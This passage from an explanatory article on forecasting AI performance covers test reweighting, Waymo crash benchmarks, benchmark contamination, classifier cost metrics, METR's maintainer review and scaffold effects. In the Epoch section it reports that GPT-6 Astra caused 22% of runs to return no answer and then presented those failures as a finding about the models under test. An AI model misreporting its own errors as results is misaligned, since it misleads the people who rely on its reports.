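Σ q(μ) · E[R(π, μ)] = Σ p(μ) · [q(μ) / p(μ)] · E[R(π, μ)]

The weight for each kind of request is its new share divided by its old one, w(μ) = q(μ) / p(μ). The company finds the new shares by classifying a sample of recent requests, without anyone having to mark the assistant's answers to them. Simple requests get a weight of 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, medium ones 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and hard ones 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The company then multiplies every test result by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights.

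With 500 test requests in the old proportions and typical results, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of request | Tested | Resolved | Weight | Weighted tests | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 300 | 285 | 1/3 | 100 | 95 |
| Medium | 150 | 105 | 1 | 150 | 105 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 5 | 250 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 400 | | 500 | 250 |

The weighted score is 250 / 500, the correct 50%. But it is less precise than an ordinary score from 500 requests, because half of it now rests on 50 hard ones. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

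n(effective) = (Σw)² / Σw² = 500² / (300 × 1/9 + 150 × 1 + 50 × 25) ≈ 174

The weighted test is about as informative as 174 requests drawn from the new mix, which gives a 95% margin of about ±7.4 points. That margin is slightly too wide here. If the company estimates the three success rates separately and combines them using the known shares in the new mix, the margin is about ±6.0 points. Nearly all the error comes from the hard requests in both cases, so testing 200 more of those would reduce the ±6.0 to about ±3.4.

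Readers of public benchmarks can do something similar when the developer publishes a score for each subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting those scores by how often users face each subject, where feasible, instead of counting all subjects equally. In its baseline model, a benchmark that gives equal weight to every gap in a system's knowledge understates users' average uncertainty (measured as a variance) by half, because a wide gap affects more users than a narrow one.

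### Waymo's adjusted crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses the same method to compare its cars with human drivers. Its taxis don't drive in the same places or at the same hours as the average person, so the average human crash rate is a poor benchmark. Here the human drivers are the "system" whose performance needs reweighting.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the areas around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell s they calculated the human crash rate λₛ from police records and traffic counts. They then averaged these rates, using the miles mₛ that Waymo's cars had driven in each cell as the weights:

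Adjusted human rate = Σ mₛ · λₛ / Σ mₛ

In San Francisco, adjusting the human rate of police-reported crashes to match where Waymo's cars drove raised it from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because the cars spent more of their time in areas where people crash more often. In the Phoenix area, the same adjustment raised the rate from 4.31 to 4.91.

The time of day matters too. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but crash at least twice as often per mile in those hours as they do on average. The share of miles that Waymo's fleet drives overnight is four times as large. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted for both place and time over 127 million driverless miles. The adjustment raised the human benchmark to 1.41 to 1.71 times its original level, depending on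 crash severity. Against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been roughly 69% to 75%.

All of these studies come from Waymo, which has an interest in a high human benchmark. However, Chen and colleagues used public data for that benchmark, and Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) announced a file of its mileage by location, so outsiders can repeat the adjustment.

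Reweighting suits this problem unusually well because the location and time of a trip are easy to record, and people have driven nearly everywhere that the taxis go. Chen and colleagues had to exclude only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles for lack of human traffic data. The main weakness is that streets within a cell can differ. Chen and colleagues note that coarse cells tend to bring the adjusted rate closer to the unadjusted one, so the correction may be too small. Nobody can check the correction directly, because no group of human drivers has driven exactly the taxis' mix of trips.

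### When weighting fails

Weighting can't correct for tasks that the test left out. If p(μ) is 0, the weight q(μ) / p(μ) is undefined. Suppose 10% of the support company's new requests are in a language it never tested, and the other 90% follow the new mix. The tested part contributes 0.9 × 50 = 45 points, and the untested part could contribute anything from 0 to 10. The average is therefore between 45% and 55%, and only tests in that language, or an assumption about how well the system performs in it, can narrow the range.

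A test that barely covers a kind of task has almost the same problem. If only two of the 500 test requests had been hard, the estimate for half of the new traffic would depend on those two results. Similarly, Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves during training only within a range of difficulty that contains no test questions, its benchmark score may not change at all, and rerunning the same questions more often won't reveal the improvement.

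Weighting also fails when the success rate on one kind of request changes. Large customers' hard requests may be harder than the old hard requests. If the assistant resolves only 10% of the new ones, its true average is 45%, but the weighted score is still 50%.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They measured the model's performance by its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cancelling customers it finds. When they added more users who rarely listened, importance weighting estimated the new F1 score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed.

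Next they simulated a data fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. To the weighting method this looked like another rise in inactive users, who often cancel. In reality many of these users were as active as ever. The average error was now 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from making no correction. The two changes had a similar effect on the recorded inputs, so the inputs alone couldn't show which one had happened. (More generally, nobody can work out accuracy on new inputs from unmarked answers without making some assumption about what has changed.)

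Sometimes a misleading cue disappears when the mix changes. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on similar images but may miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Correcting the test score for this would require weighting collapsed lungs with and without a tube separately, rather than only healthy and collapsed lungs. That is possible only if somebody has thought of the tube and the test contains enough images without one.

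### The ImageNet replication

Researchers can try to draw new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones and still fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photos from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paying online workers to check them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

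Sampling error was only about ±1 point, too small to explain the drop in accuracy on the new test set. Newer models had had more opportunity to be tuned to the old test set, but they did not lose more accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against repeated tuning as the cause. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

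They also showed how sensitive the scores were to the choice of images. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. From the same pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues put together three test sets:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
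| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images, but accuracy varied by 14 points between them. The result for the first set was puzzling because its selection frequencies matched those of the original images, which averaged 0.71, so it should have been about as difficult.

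Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the match was less close than it looked. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. They compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins look the same as two-headed ones, but they will behave like ordinary coins on the next flip. In the same way, a candidate photo with a high measured frequency was often a less clear one that had scored high by chance. This happened less often with the original ImageNet images, because they had already passed a strict selection.

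Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. They then used importance weighting to match the new images to the original selection frequencies, which cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained with 40 workers reduced it further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The selection of images therefore explained about 8.1 points of the drop. The rest could come from other differences between the images or from tuning. Importance weights based on a noisy measurement thus correct only part of a shift.

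Rankings don't always hold up after a shift as well as they did here. Researchers use the term "accuracy on the line" for the pattern in which models that do better on the old distribution also do better on the new one. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo, whose work Stanford HAI describes, argue that this pattern fails when models can exploit misleading cues such as the chest tube. A model that relies more heavily on the cue may outscore other models on the test but do worse than them in the clinic.

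### Language models on fresh questions

Reweighting can't correct for leaked questions either. If a language model saw nearly all of a benchmark in training, its old results give almost no evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar questions, so testers need new questions.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, produced these automatically. A language model turned each benchmark problem into a template, a generator of suitable values and a program that computes the answer. The new versions needed the same calculation but had different numbers, names or wording. Experts checked all 220 of the versions based on competition problems and accepted every one. Cheng and colleagues then tested 16 models, mostly from 2025, on four mathematics benchmarks:

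| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems, widely circulated) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 points |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely circulated) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 points |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 points |
| AIME 2024 (hard, circulated for longer) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 points |

AIME is an American competition for strong school students. All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both years' problems. The drop was twice as large for the older year, and this pattern held when two other models wrote the new versions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models had become familiar with particular AIME problems.

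That seems the most likely explanation. Competition problems often use carefully chosen numbers, and changing them may remove a shortcut. The Beyond-AIME result suggests that the procedure doesn't generally make hard problems harder, but it can't rule this out for the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Cheng and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to repeat the procedure on problems published after every model's training ended. They also give a 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points for the AIME 2024 drop, but this reflects only variation between models. The uncertainty is larger for other competition problems.

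Unlike in the ImageNet replication, some models changed rank. One fell from a tie for fourth to twelfth on AIME 2024, and another lost 29 points.

Other studies have found anything from large drops to none. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed only the numbers in GSM8K problems and reported drops of 12 to 26 points for three open models. This seems hard to reconcile with the rise of 0.35 points in *VeRA*. The results may differ partly because Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly. Some of those answers were probably lucky, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even with the same numbers.

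Scores can also drop sharply when problems are changed so that the usual method of solving them no longer works. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.2% on the benchmark MATH-500 and 77.8% on a set of problems altered in this way. But the altered problems come from the hardest level of the original collection, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the alterations.

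A system that has mastered a kind of task can stay just as accurate when the details change. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on 684 short programs, each with its original input and ten altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.10% right on the original inputs and 99.36% on the altered ones.

New questions are less artificial than altered ones, but it is harder to keep their difficulty constant. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) set aside puzzles posted online since May 2026, after most of the models they tested had been trained. They warn that a lower score on these puzzles could mean either that the models had been trained on the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Their evaluation set also has only 56 of the new puzzles, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±13 points.

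The way questions are written also matters. *Test of Time* (2025) tested models on two kinds of question about the same research papers. The models scored no lower on papers published after their training when the questions were multi-step ones that a language model had written from the papers. They scored clearly lower on the newer papers when the questions were sentences from the papers with a gap to fill in. A steady score on new questions therefore doesn't prove that a model hadn't seen the source material.

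### Does open-ended use have a distribution?

The methods so far assume that there is a distribution q to correct for. Critics can object that no such distribution exists for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users can combine tasks at will. Nobody can list the possible tasks, let alone give each a probability, and what people ask for depends partly on what the chatbot can do. An average over an undefined distribution has no clear meaning, and neither does the distance between two such distributions. Recht and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem even with photographs. They write of the old and new image distributions, "We typically lack a precise definition of either".

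One response is to spread the weight evenly across the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues prove that this is the only choice that never understates the average difference between two models when nothing is known about where on the scale they differ. For the support assistant, equal weight on the three kinds of request would give 62%. Even weighting is a reasonable convention for comparing models, but it isn't a forecast, because there is no reason to expect requests to arrive in equal thirds. It also depends on the scale, because stretching one end changes what counts as even.

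Under the no-free-lunch theorems, no method beats any other on average. As Hernández-Orallo explains, the theorems assume that shuffling the problems leaves their distribution unchanged. If that were true, success on the tested tasks would reveal nothing about the others. Any forecast for untested tasks therefore needs an assumption about how those tasks relate to the tested ones. Past scores can still be useful, because real problems come from physical processes and living creatures and so have regularities that a system can learn. But the theorems don't specify the real distribution, so they can't resolve the objection.

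A better reply is that a forecast only needs the mix of tasks to stay stable for long enough, which can be tested. The support company can use January's mix of requests to forecast February's success rate, then grade a sample of February's answers to see how far off the forecast was. If the forecasts are good for several months, past use is a workable guide to later use, even if nobody can define the full class of tasks. AI developers have started to forecast from past conversations in much the same way.

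Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mainly in a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the human crash rate, adjusted for where Waymo drove, was lower than the city average. As the service expanded into busier districts, the adjusted rate rose above the average, then levelled off. A forecast based on the first months would have been wrong about the later ones, but one made after the expansion would have been much more accurate.

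Past use is less helpful for a product that has no users yet, or after an upgrade that leads people to try new things. A month of records may also contain no examples of rare tasks. A mix that is right for the whole population can still be wrong for one person. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss employers who use a system's predictions to judge job applicants. They argue that an employer has to justify why its reference population is relevant to a particular applicant, who may resemble past employees in everything on record but differ in something nobody recorded.

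## What happens when success is valued or judged differently?

A new mix of tasks changes p in the formula for aggregate performance. The forecast can fail just as badly when only R changes, which happens when people value or judge the same results differently. The support company might decide that some mistakes are far more expensive than others, or raise its standard for calling a request resolved.

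### Error costs and class proportions

Researchers first studied this problem in *classifiers*, systems that sort cases into classes such as fraudulent and genuine payments. Developers often build a classifier in one context and use it in another. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) use "operating condition" in its older, technical sense, for the parameters that describe the context, usually the proportion of each class and the cost of each kind of error. In the notation of Φ, the class proportions belong to p and the error costs belong to R. A change in the class proportions is a label shift.

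Suppose the support company wants software that flags urgent messages, such as reports of a dangerous fault, so that staff can read them at once. One message in ten is urgent. System A misses 5% of the urgent messages and raises a false alarm on 20% of the others. System B misses 20% and raises false alarms on 5%. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a formula for the expected cost per case, which here becomes

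Expected cost = 0.1 × miss rate × cost of a miss + 0.9 × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

If each kind of error costs 1, then

A: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.005 + 0.180 = 0.185

B: 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.020 + 0.045 = 0.065

and B is clearly better. But an urgent message left in the queue may cost the company 20 times as much as an unnecessary interruption. In that case

A: 0.005 × 20 + 0.180 = 0.280

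B: 0.020 × 20 + 0.045 = 0.445

and A is better, although both systems make the same errors on the same messages as before. They break even when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The company therefore doesn't need an exact figure for the cost of a miss, only a good idea of whether it is above or below nine.

Accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, is 81.5% for A and 93.5% for B. A program that never flags anything would score 90%, well above A. Provost and Fawcett describe a more extreme case where one class outnumbers the other by 999 to 1, so a program can reach 99.9% accuracy by always naming the common class. They find it hard to imagine a field in which the two kinds of error matter equally.

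A is better than B whenever the cost ratio, multiplied by the ratio of urgent to other messages, is above 1. With a cost ratio of 20 and one urgent message in ten, the product is 20 × 1/9, or about 2.2. If only one message in 50 were urgent, and the rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, the product would be 20 × 1/49, or about 0.4, and B would be better again. A developer who publishes both error rates, not just an accuracy score, lets every buyer do this calculation with their own figures.

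### Decision thresholds

A and B could even be the same model with different settings. Many classifiers give each case a score, often an estimated probability, and flag it if the score is above a *threshold*. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If P is the probability that a message is urgent, flagging it is the cheaper choice on average when

(1 − P) × cost of a false alarm < P × cost of a miss

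If missing an urgent message is as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag every message whose estimated probability of being urgent is above 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it should flag every message above 1/21, or about 4.8%. So when the relative harm of the two errors changes, the company may only have to move the threshold. This rule works well only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the messages with an estimate of 5% are urgent.

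A graph called the *ROC curve* shows the options. It plots the hit rate (the share of urgent messages flagged) against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Provost and Fawcett point out that all the points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope depends only on the operating condition:

Slope = (cost of a false alarm × share of other messages) / (cost of a miss × share of urgent messages)

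For the support company, the slope is 9 with equal costs and 0.45 with a cost ratio of 20. To offset each one-point rise in the false alarm rate, the hit rate must therefore rise by 9 points in the first case and 0.45 points in the second. Moving from B to A raises both rates by 15 points, so it is worthwhile with a cost ratio of 20 but not with equal costs.

Some classifiers are not the best choice at any slope, and a company can discard them. The others lie on the upper-left edge of the graph, the "ROC convex hull". Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping all of these, choosing among them once the costs and proportions are known, and choosing again if those change. They show that this hybrid does at least as well as the best available classifier under any target condition. The guarantee depends on how accurately the error rates were measured.

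### What common metrics assume about costs

Testers often don't know how serious different errors will be for the eventual users. In that case, they can average the expected loss over many possible operating conditions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that several common metrics amount to such an average, each under a different assumption about how users will set the threshold.

One of their examples compares a naive Bayes model (a simple probability model) with a decision tree on the same data. Naive Bayes looks better on *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, with 0.791 against 0.671 for the tree. AUC equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The tree looks better on the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better on this metric, and the tree gets 0.231 against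 0.328 for naive Bayes.

To explain the conflict, let c be the cost of a miss as a share of the two error costs added together. It runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. With every value of c equally likely, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated these expected losses:

| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|---|
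| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| By treating scores as probabilities and adjusting to c | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| So that the share of cases flagged equals c | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

The naive Bayes scores rank the cases well but are poor estimates of probability. A user who relies only on the ranking, as in the last row, gets the lowest loss in the table by using naive Bayes. A user who treats the scores as probabilities does better with the tree. Which model is better therefore depends on how users will set the threshold and on the range of losses their errors could cause.

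All three rows assume that every value of c is equally likely. Drummond and Holte made the same assumption in 2006, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that it may be unrealistic in many situations. Drummond and Holte also developed the *cost curve*, which plots a classifier's expected loss against the operating condition instead of averaging it away. If x combines the costs and class proportions on a scale from 0 to 1, the curves for the two urgent-message systems are straight lines:

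A: 0.05x + 0.20(1 − x)

B: 0.20x + 0.05(1 − x)

The average over all values of x is 0.125 for both A and B, but the support company has only one value of x, which depends on its costs. With equal costs, x is 0.10 and B is far better. If the cost ratio is 20, x rises to about 0.69 and A is far better.

The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that the AUC is an incoherent summary of classification performance. If users always choose the best threshold for their misclassification costs, comparing classifiers by AUC amounts to assuming different costs for each classifier, though the costs should depend on the problem. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that if users set thresholds in other ways, the AUC corresponds to an expected loss with the same costs for every classifier. Both arguments are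 sound under their own assumptions, so the AUC is suitable for some uses and misleading for others.

A chatbot usually has no visible threshold, but its errors have costs too. When the support assistant fails to resolve a request, it may pass the customer to an employee or promise a refund that the company doesn't owe. The original R gives 0 in both cases. Suppose a resolved request saves the company €5, a handover saves nothing and a wrong promise costs €15. An assistant that scores 80% is then worth €400 per 100 requests if all its failures are handovers, and €100 if they are all wrong promises.

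### METR's study of software maintainers

If only the costs change, the company can recalculate its forecast from the errors it has already counted. A new standard of success means somebody has to judge the answers again, but the company doesn't have to rerun the assistant if it kept the old answers. Suppose it now counts a request as resolved only if the customer agrees. If customers agree in 85% of the cases that staff had marked as resolved, and in none of the others, the forecast falls from 80% to 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%.

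In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked at a different way of judging computer code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a change to a program as correct if it passes hidden tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

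The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

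The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which their projects had accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. The difference may come partly from the artificial setting, but it also shows that maintainers' standards vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

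METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 changes and has a 95% margin of about ±13 points. If the true rate were at either end of that range, the adjusted gap would still be large, at about 16 or 30 points. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were again roughly half the automated ones, so the gap doesn't come only from strictness about finishing touches.

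The study assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR's check of 31 such changes on 27 issues found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit, which found many overly strict tests, suggests that such errors may be more common among the hardest issues. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed:

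- The code was of poor quality, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code.
- The change did not properly fix the problem.

Only the first reason clearly reflects a different standard. The other two mean that the code did not work, which the tests were supposed to detect. The 24 points therefore reflect partly a stricter standard and partly measurement error under the old one. The share of each varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without fixing the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

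The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Subtracting 24 points from a benchmark score is therefore not a reliable way to forecast how another project's maintainers would respond.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to revise their code, whereas human developers usually improve a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, on old issues whose solutions they might have recognised. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 points a year. When it kept only models that had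 been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The choice of standard matters even more for figures derived from the score. METR often reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but that alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference.

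### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on the kind of work its own staff do. In the first round, held in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and attempted each task once without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague.

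Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this does not mean the models can do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

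R can be the share of requirements a result meets, or it can be whether the whole result is acceptable. If a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so complete success is more common than this. But The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar contrast on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, yet it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

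The Remote Labor Index is another all-or-nothing measure. Human judges decide whether an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. A low score under a strict standard can rise quickly, though the newer agents also had better software around the model.

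In November 2026 Epoch tested six models again, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable scored about 82% on Epoch's own work and Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

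A buyer relying on the index would have expected the two leading models to do about equally well. The result doesn't show why that forecast failed, because both the tasks and the standard for success had changed. Benchmarks mostly contain well-defined problems with answers that a program can grade, while Epoch's tasks include open-ended work that people judge. Fable may be better at the kinds of task Epoch chose, or better at meeting a human reviewer's expectations on any task.

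Chance may also have played a part, because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied across 11 tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on their average difference would be about ±15 points. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so the test leans towards work that models can't yet do.

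To separate the two causes, Epoch could mark the same work twice, once with simple automatic checks and once by the employee standard, much as METR did with code. If Fable led only under the employee standard, the standard would be the more likely cause of its lead, but if it led under both, the tasks would be the more likely cause.

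## What happens when the tools, computing resources or users change?

A forecast can also fail when the tasks, the marking and the AI model all stay the same. Suppose the support company tested its assistant with access to customers' order records, and a new privacy rule then removes that access. If the success rate on medium requests drops from 70% to 40% and the other two rates don't change, the average falls from 80% to 71%. In the formula, π has changed, because the system includes its tools.

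Developers and leaderboards usually put a score next to a model's name, but the score belongs to the model in a particular *set-up*. The main parts are these:

| Part of the set-up | Why it affects the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | It tells the model what to do and in what form to answer. |
| Scaffold | It controls what the model sees after each action and when an attempt ends. |
| Tools | An assistant that can't open order records can't answer questions about an order. |
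| Time and token limits | An agent that reaches a limit has to hand in unfinished work. |
| Memory and processors | A program that needs more memory than it has will crash. |
| Number of attempts | A user who can try again and keep the best result gets more tasks done. |
| Hosting service | It may cut answers short or fail to apply a setting. |
| Person using the system | People leave out details, misread answers or ignore good advice. |

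How much the test setup affects scores varies a lot. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with only 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

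Details that seem incidental to the test can also affect scores. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing should give 25%, but Epoch AI measured an average of 15% for the older model Yi-34B-Chat because it often didn't write its answers in the required form. The developer MiniMax reports that its model's score on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own interface to the model and the standard one.

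### The same model with different software

The clearest example of a scaffold effect comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had built a standard scaffold for it, CORE-Agent, so that every model would face the same conditions. In December 2025 the team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which compares CORE-Agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software:

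| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four with one scaffold and the worst with the other. There were 45 tasks, so its loss was only four tasks and may be luck. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is far too many to be luck. Its better set-up was also cheaper. The run that scored 78% cost $87 and the one that scored 42% cost $169, according to HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

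The HAL team isn't sure what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have got in the way of stronger ones. Either explanation would make it risky to carry a score over from one scaffold to another, even for the same model on the same tasks. (The team also found faulty grading, and correcting it raised the 78% to 95%.)

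### Epoch AI's software upgrade

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. It reports that their performance improved "significantly", but its change log gives no before-and-after scores. Even those scores wouldn't show how much each change contributed, because all three were made together. Epoch's default chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. That seems right, since a reader comparing a January score with a March one could easily attribute an improvement to the model when it came from the upgrade.

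Older results suggest that the previous set-up held some models back. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's scaffold correctly, which made the whole attempt fail. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with that scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another, Agentless. Sampling error on 500 tasks could not explain a gap of almost 25 points.

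In the new setup, the model takes one action at a time, sees the result and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It has a command line and two editing tools, in the styles that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The limits are 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of stored text that the model rereads. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as an endless loop.

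Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. This can't change scores much. Even a model that solved every other task and none of these would gain only 3.2 points from the omission, and most of the 16 are solvable.

These examples involve old models, and a better scaffold can add little on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% with a standard scaffold in September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026). Harder tests leave more room for the scaffold to make a difference. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in building financial spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them in the coding program Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is about 16 tasks against 8, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

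### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

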